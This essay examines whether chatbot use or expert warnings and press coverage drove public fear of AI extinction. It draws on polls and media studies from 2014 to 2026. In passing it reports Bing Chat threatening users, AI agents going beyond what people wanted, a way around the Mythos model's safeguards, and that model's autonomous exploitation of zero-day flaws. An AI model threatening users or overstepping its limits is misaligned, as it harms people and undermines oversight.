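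Warnings do work, but one set of headlines changes minds only a little. The experiments ran in 2024, when most people had already had a year to hear the famous warnings, so the same headlines might have had more effect in 2023 on people new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard book talk, gives a hint of this. It reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 people rose from 50% to 70% during the evening, and that the estimates of those new to the subject changed most. The audience may not be typical of the public, however, because they had chosen to attend and few ordinary voters start with an estimate as high as 50%.

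Getting people to believe a warning is also easier than getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. This fits polls from 2023, in which many people said they feared the end of the human race but seldom worried about AI from day to day.

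In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) studied how Twitter users wrote about AI between 2007 and 2018. They found that people associated AI's risks mainly with human extinction, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed it to experts who had taken public positions, since no disaster had occurred. They didn't track how the message spread between accounts, so their evidence is largely the timing. ChatGPT can't have caused the association, because it was released about eight years later.

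The Existential Risk Observatory's repeated surveys provide a rough check on whether the warnings of 2023 had a lasting effect on the public. Before showing participants anything, the Observatory counted how many named AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of human extinction. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% of American participants did so in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. The first increase came over four months that included Bing Chat, GPT-4, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay. The second came over a full year that included Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, and it is small enough to be chance with samples of about 300. If those two warnings greatly increased awareness, most of the effect had disappeared by the following spring.

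### Did the news of 2020 leave room for GPT-3?

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper three days after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. Three days after publication, 36% of American news stories mentioned Floyd, according to Media Cloud's *2020* (2021), an analysis of over 27 million stories. The pandemic featured in 37% of the year's stories, and in nearly 75% during the first wave in spring. Another 10% mentioned the presidential election.

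The pandemic dominated front pages elsewhere only slightly less. In *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Krawczyk, Chelkowski and colleagues (2021) collected front-page articles from 172 news websites in 11 countries. Between January and mid-October 2020, 25.3% of the articles were about the pandemic, and the share was at least 20% in every country. Donald Trump received about a tenth as much coverage, even though it was an election year.

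Climate change, another long-term danger, lost coverage in 2020. Nexus Media News (2021) reported that the evening news and Sunday shows on America's main broadcast networks gave it 112 minutes that year, half as much as in 2019, although California had its biggest wildfire ever and the Atlantic had a record number of named storms. The networks evidently neglected a well-established threat that year, and they would have been even less likely to cover an argument about machines that didn't exist yet.

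But new stories can still get coverage in a crowded year. *Local News Online and COVID in the U.S* (2021) shows that coverage of the Floyd protests displaced pandemic news in June 2020, just as infections were rising again, and that sport and the election did the same later. Reporters covered GPT-3 too, but they mostly left out extinction, and a shortage of space doesn't easily explain that omission.

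The year after open sign-up began in November 2021 provides a better test. If the pandemic had been holding back interest in AI, interest should have grown as the pandemic receded, but German news outlets published slightly less about AI in 2022 than in 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the new dominant story, could also have displaced AI coverage in 2022. But the war was still going on in early 2023, when German coverage of AI multiplied.

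The press also had room for a strange story about AI in 2022. That June, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine went on a media tour to say that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, comparing it to an eight-year-old who happened to know physics. Techdirt calls this the first big news story about language models, though journalists mostly didn't believe him.

The news of the day also cannot explain why GPT-3's own users stayed calm. Someone who spent whole nights talking to the GPT-3 chatbot Samantha could see what it was able to do without reading about it in the news. At most, the pandemic meant that fewer people heard about GPT-3 and that a warning about it was less likely to spread.

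### The race between Microsoft and Google

In February 2023 Microsoft and Google presented their chatbots, Bing Chat and Bard, one right after the other. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and Google's business depended on search, so the press could cover AI as a contest between two giant companies.

A race between developers strengthens the case for alarm, because a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skip tests that might find a dangerous fault before release. This point was central to the pause letter, which DW described as a warning about giants such as Google and Microsoft racing to build AI. Hinton told *The New York Times* that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft's chatbot threatened its core business, and that the competition might now be impossible to stop without some form of global regulation.

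GPT-3 had not started any such race that the public could see. The race that Jones feared in July 2020 had still not appeared nine months later. This is one of the clearest differences between the two periods, and it didn't depend on ordinary people trying a chatbot.

The rivalry between Microsoft and Google, however, arose partly from people's use of ChatGPT, which had just revealed the size of the audience the companies were competing for. This gives little support to the idea that using ChatGPT caused the alarm, since the companies were responding to its popularity, and its users could have been delighted with it. German coverage of AI rose by half between January and February, which is consistent with the contest drawing more attention to AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether it also made people more afraid.

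### Did the warnings need ChatGPT?

Supporters of the hands-on explanation can reasonably reply that people listened to the warnings of 2023 only because millions had already used ChatGPT.

Business Insider noted that Yudkowsky had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, so his message was old by the time *TIME* printed it, four months after ChatGPT came out. Journalists at the time connected the warnings with the chatbot. The Associated Press report *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) called sounding alarms about AI "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era". The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023) attributed the growing number of dire warnings largely to the rapid development of tools such as ChatGPT. These are only impressions, but they carry some weight because journalists decide which warnings to print.

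Using ChatGPT may even have contributed to one of the expert warnings. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Hinton became more uneasy the more he used it. He also gave interviewers other reasons for his concern, some of which predated the chatbot. Because he had spent his life thinking about neural networks, his unease is a poor guide to what a teacher or a dermatologist would feel, though news coverage of it could affect them both.

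The extinction statement's organizers also believed that part of their audience was already worried. In their press release, they wrote that the statement "affirms growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The poll came before the statement, so the statement can't have caused that result, though the earlier warnings may have contributed.

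The reply has two weaknesses. First, Neri and Cozman's study suggests that experts could spread talk of extinction before people had a capable chatbot to use, so using one can't be strictly necessary. Second, at least 80% of people in each of the Observatory's April 2023 groups had heard of ChatGPT, while other surveys that spring found that few Americans had tried it. Someone who has only heard of ChatGPT can still connect a letter about GPT-4 with something real. ChatGPT's fame, rather than its use, may therefore have helped the warnings, whereas GPT-3 was famous only among people who followed technology.

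Bing Chat shows that people can become alarmed about AI with little hands-on use, since most of those who heard about its threats had never received one. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post by someone who looks forward to more such episodes, argues that strange behaviour by released systems gives safety researchers a chance to be heard.

### Was it a media panic?

Weiss-Blatt accepts that warnings and coverage drove the fear, but thinks the fear was unjustified. She argues in Techdirt that exaggerated promises about AI led to exaggerated claims about its dangers, and that competition for outlandish headlines led to *TIME*'s June cover, "The End of Humanity". By her account, opinion pages filled with doomsday theories, and legislators invited campaigners who predicted the end of the world. She says that more than 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money came from Open Philanthropy,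 a foundation that also provided most of the wider movement's half a billion dollars in funding.

The money is a weak explanation for the timing. By her own account it had been flowing since 2014, so campaigners also had funds in 2020, when GPT-3 gave them an opportunity that they either didn't take or couldn't turn into headlines. Funding can explain why organisations were ready to publish letters in 2023, but not why the press and the public suddenly took notice of them.

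Other critics blame the companies. CJR quotes a tweet by the linguist Emily Bender saying that "AI bros" shout about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Others think that talk of extinction makes company heads look both powerful and responsible. If company heads wanted that, OpenAI missed a chance in 2020, when Altman told an excited public to expect less of GPT-3. The company did have more to gain in 2023, when lawmakers were starting to write rules for its products.

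The editors of *Nature* objected mainly that talk of doomsday distracted from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial and disputes it. Hoes and Gilardi tested the editors' claim and found that people who saw headlines about extinction were not consistently less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Every group rated such immediate harms as more likely than a catastrophe. These findings are evidence against the editors' objection, but they don't show that the warnings were right.

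Studies of press coverage only partly support the idea of a panic. Ryazanov and colleagues found far more articles about AI after ChatGPT's release, but the share of their language that concerned danger changed only modestly. Their collection ends too early to include *TIME*'s cover and the rest of that summer. Bruinsma and colleagues followed Swedish opinion pages until October and still found that warnings about long-term risk increased less than warnings about present problems. A few spectacular headlines can make coverage look more apocalyptic than it is on average, and those headlines may be what readers remember.

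The word "panic" implies that people were more afraid than the danger justified, and no survey can show whether they were. It is possible to test whether the press spread the fear. The ideal test would have followed the same people from the autumn of 2022 to the summer of 2023, recording whether they used a chatbot, whether they heard the warnings, and how worried they were about extinction.

| If the cause was | Used a chatbot, missed the warnings | Heard the warnings, never used a chatbot | Did both |
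|---|---|---|---|
| Use | More worried | No change | More worried |
| Warnings and coverage | No change | More worried | More worried |
| Warnings, but only for people with experience of a chatbot | No change | No change | More worried |

No survey from that period seems to have done this. Polling from countries where newspapers reported the letters but OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT would be a useful substitute, if pollsters there asked about extinction both before and after the letters.

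Polls suggest that the later warnings had less effect than their fame implies. Americans' everyday worry about AI barely rose between mid-April and early June 2023, when Hinton left Google and the extinction statement came out. YouGov found no more fear that AI would end the human race in November than in April. The pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay could still have had a large effect in the few days before YouGov's April poll, since there is no earlier result to compare it with.

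A panic should also fade when the headlines do. Searches about existential risk did fall later in 2023, but the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction kept rising in the Observatory's surveys, to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own, but a passing scare would have made the share fall over time.

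## In other years, did worry about AI follow its use?

If using AI makes people worry about it, worry should also follow use in years other than 2020 and 2023. In 2014 and 2015, famous people warned about AI when the public had nothing like a chatbot to try. After 2023, chatbot use grew enormously. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld a model because of what it could do, when half of American adults were already using other chatbots.

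### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in the British newspaper *The Independent*, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but "potentially our worst mistake in history". Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, follows the subject through the British press from that article onward. In *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines much cleverer than people begin to design machines of their own.

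Elon Musk called AI probably "our biggest existential threat" in October 2014 and later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, according to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Bill Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as quoted in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017). In the summer of 2015, Stephen Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter asking for a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter was not mainly about machines escaping control.

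Several of the same names reappear in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and Musk and Russell signed it. In December 2015 Musk and other worried backers also announced OpenAI, a $1 billion project to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Worry about AI therefore helped to create the company that later released ChatGPT, the chatbot that is supposed to have caused the alarm in 2023.

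In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from a 30-year period for paragraphs about AI or robots, and paid workers to label the hopes and fears in over 8,000 of them. By the mid-2010s, the fear of losing control of AI appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles as in the 1980s. It was still rare, with 231 mentions in 30 years. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

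Coverage of AI had also been rising steeply since late 2009, well before Bostrom's book and the other famous warnings. Fast and Horvitz found a similar increase between 2010 and 2015 in Reddit users' discussion of losing control of AI.

Nerlich got a different result by searching a news database for AI together with "existential risk". The search found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, but the number rose noticeably only from about 2017. The choice of phrase may partly explain the difference, because "existential risk" was mostly a specialists' term in 2014, and an article could easily quote Hawking on the end of the human race without using it.

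### Worry before there was anything to use

The best guide to public opinion during this wave is a poll from the end of March 2015, in which 44% of Americans worried that intelligent machines might endanger humanity's survival. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing. Most people owned a device with voice recognition, but nobody had a program that could write an essay. A large minority was worried anyway, so people can worry about an AI catastrophe without having used a capable AI.

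The same poll is some evidence against the view that public worry follows experts and the press. People who had heard a lot about "recent developments" in AI were about as worried for humanity as those who had heard nothing, though they had not necessarily heard Hawking's warning. Without a figure from 2013, we also can't tell whether the warnings increased worry. Many of the people who were worried may have been thinking of films.

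People who relied on technology a great deal were less worried (36%) than people who didn't rely on it at all (56%). Education probably explains part of this, since 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

Monmouth University Polling Institute also repeated a question that another pollster had asked in 1987, about whether AI would do society more harm than good. The share who said more harm was 39% in 1987, 42% in 2015 and 41% in January 2023. By this measure, general worry barely changed over 36 years that included the spread of home computers, smartphones and GPT-3, and the first two months of ChatGPT.

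### LaMDA in 2022

Google's chatbot LaMDA is a smaller case of people hearing about a system they couldn't use. When the engineer Blake Lemoine called it sentient in June 2022, almost everyone with an opinion of it had formed that opinion from other people's accounts.

Worry about AI barely changed between November 2021 and December 2022. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down Pew's surveys by age, and the share who were more concerned than excited moved by no more than two points in any age group. Among adults under 30, it fell slightly, from 31% to 29%.

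LaMDA got heavy press coverage, so coverage alone doesn't seem to be enough to worry people. Its content probably matters too. Lemoine said a machine might have feelings, which is more a reason to wonder how we should treat it than a reason to fear it. Journalists also mostly disbelieved him, whereas in 2014 and 2023 famous people backed the warnings.

### Three years of growing use

Few Americans had tried a chatbot in the spring of 2023. By February 2026, about half of adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which describes a substantial rise since the summer of 2024.

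General worry about AI did not grow along with its use. These are the shares of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

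Overall concern stayed steady, but adults under 30 became much more concerned after 2024, and people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned every year.

Other pollsters found larger changes in worry, but these didn't follow use either. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who believe that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Use grew throughout. The fall fits Sam Altman's argument that people need time to get used to the technology, but the rise in 2026 is hard to explain that way.

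Fear of extinction also fell for a while. In YouGov's polling, 46% of Americans expressed some concern about AI ending the human race in April 2023, and 37% did in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The figure was back up to 43% in June 2025, but the margin of error was about 4 points, so some of that recovery may be noise. If each additional month of chatbot use made people more afraid of a catastrophe, the figure should have been far above 46% by then.

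### Why young adults became more worried

Young adults are the main exception. Most of them use chatbots, and they have become more worried about AI, which suggests that use and worry are linked. Gallup found the same shift as Pew, with the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Expected job losses alone don't seem to explain why concern differs by age. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, 72% expect the same, up from 69%, but their overall concern fell by nine points over those two years. Perhaps the prospect of fewer jobs is more worrying to people who have yet to find one.

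Young adults also expect AI to make creativity and human connection scarcer, and those who use chatbots are as likely to say the tools hurt their own creativity as to say they help it. The complaint about their own creativity plainly comes from experience. So using AI can make people worry about it, at least after a few years and about their own work and abilities. These worries are not about extinction, and they appeared long after these users first tried ChatGPT.

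### Are frequent users more afraid of extinction?

The best survey evidence for the hands-on explanation comes from a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans on 7–11 April 2023. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

Age explains some of this gap. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI (60% against 30%), and they presumably used it more. They were also more worried about asteroids and alien invasion, which AI use would not explain. Concern about nuclear weapons did not differ by age and barely differed between frequent users and people who never used AI, as would be expected if the users were mostly young. But 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI, compared with 60% of all under-30s, so age would not fully explain the gap even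 if every frequent user had been under 30. In a sample this small, that remaining difference could be chance.

It is also unclear whether use or worry came first. People who were already fascinated or frightened by AI had more reason to try it, and frequent users were more likely to have read the pause letter and the essay in *TIME*, which had both been in the news for about two weeks. This age pattern is also the reverse of the one Monmouth found by telephone in January, when the under-35s were the least worried about humanity's survival. Either young people changed their minds very fast, or the two polling methods reach different kinds of young people.

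Later surveys don't show that people who use AI are more worried about it in general. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly said it would be good for society and 27% said it would be bad, compared with 26% and 47% of all Americans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans and 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August 2026. Working in the technology industry also seems to make little difference. When YouGov asked whether some technology, not necessarily AI, might end the human race, 43% of people who had worked in the industry were concerned, compared with 41% of everyone.

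### Could the first encounter matter only once?

The hands-on explanation is consistent with all these flat trends. Perhaps people change how they think about AI after their first good conversation with a machine, but not after their hundredth. Pew's series roughly fits that pattern, since worry jumped in 2023 and then leveled off.

But many people had their first conversation during the plateau. If 30% of American adults first used a chatbot after the summer of 2023, and this made one in five of them more concerned than excited, Pew's overall figure would have risen by six points, well outside its margin of error of 1.8. It didn't rise. For the idea to hold in this form, worry must have faded among earlier users about as fast as it grew among new ones. That could have happened, since concern did fall among people aged 50 to 64, but it would be quite a coincidence.

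The idea is harder to test for a whole society than for individuals. By the end of 2023 nearly everyone had heard what chatbots could do, and people who hadn't tried one had seen colleagues or children use one. A society can discover this only once, so no later year can repeat the experiment. A study of people who first used a chatbot in 2025 would measure the effect of first use on people who already knew what chatbots could do, unlike first users in the winter of 2022–23.

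### A model the public couldn't use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, attributes this largely to the model's skill at breaking into computers. Without human help, it could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to selected partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

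The limited access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the closest recent parallel to the limited access to GPT-3 in 2020, but officials reacted very differently. That same month, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of the country's largest banks to warn them about Mythos. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve itself then went at least three months without access to the model. Canada's banking regulator also emailed a warning to the technology chiefs of banks in April. *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the email when it was released under access-to-information rules in July.

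Officials were therefore alarmed by a model they had not used, and they remained alarmed after its release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against hacking and against questions about dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the release came less than three months after the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. The company considered the demonstration it had seen minor.

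Access to both GPT-3 and Mythos was restricted, but people were calm about GPT-3 in 2020 and alarmed about Mythos in 2026. Withholding a model doesn't explain the difference by itself, because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and many people laughed. Mythos could do a specific kind of damage that bank regulators are responsible for preventing. GPT-3's known dangers were spam, prejudice and propaganda, which no one had the same responsibility for preventing. Altman had also told people that the excitement about GPT-3 was overdone, while Anthropic described Mythos as too capable for general release, which both warned people about the model and advertised it. Thousands of hobbyists had filled Twitter with GPT-3's jokes and poems, whereas the partners testing Mythos were looking for security holes.

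The Mythos episode is a limited comparison. The officials feared cyberattacks on banks, not human extinction, and Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, though it was less confident than before about how far the model might speed up AI research. More importantly, everyone involved had lived with chatbots for three years, so the episode can't show how officials would have responded to such a warning in 2020.

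Nobody seems to have polled the public about Mythos, and general worry about AI didn't visibly change. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Quinnipiac University Poll published a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that this was an 11% increase on the previous April, so opinion of AI had worsened before Mythos. At the end of September the figure was 53%.

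### Fear of catastrophe in 2026

That September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The pollsters introduced the result by mentioning recent warnings about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that had gone beyond what people wanted. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a similar finding two weeks earlier. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, linked it to warnings from people in the industry.

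When Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, more were still concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting by themselves (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control.

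These percentages are far above the 46% of April 2023, but the questions differ, and asking whether something "could potentially" threaten survival encourages people to say yes. Far fewer agree when asked whether extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the beginning of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

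YouGov has come closest to repeating its own question from 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the 2026 figures as 61% and 44%. Concern rose sharply among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. Chatbots spread widely in those three years, but their use could explain this pattern only if it frightened liberals and left conservatives almost unaffected. It seems more likely that the two groups were listening to different people.
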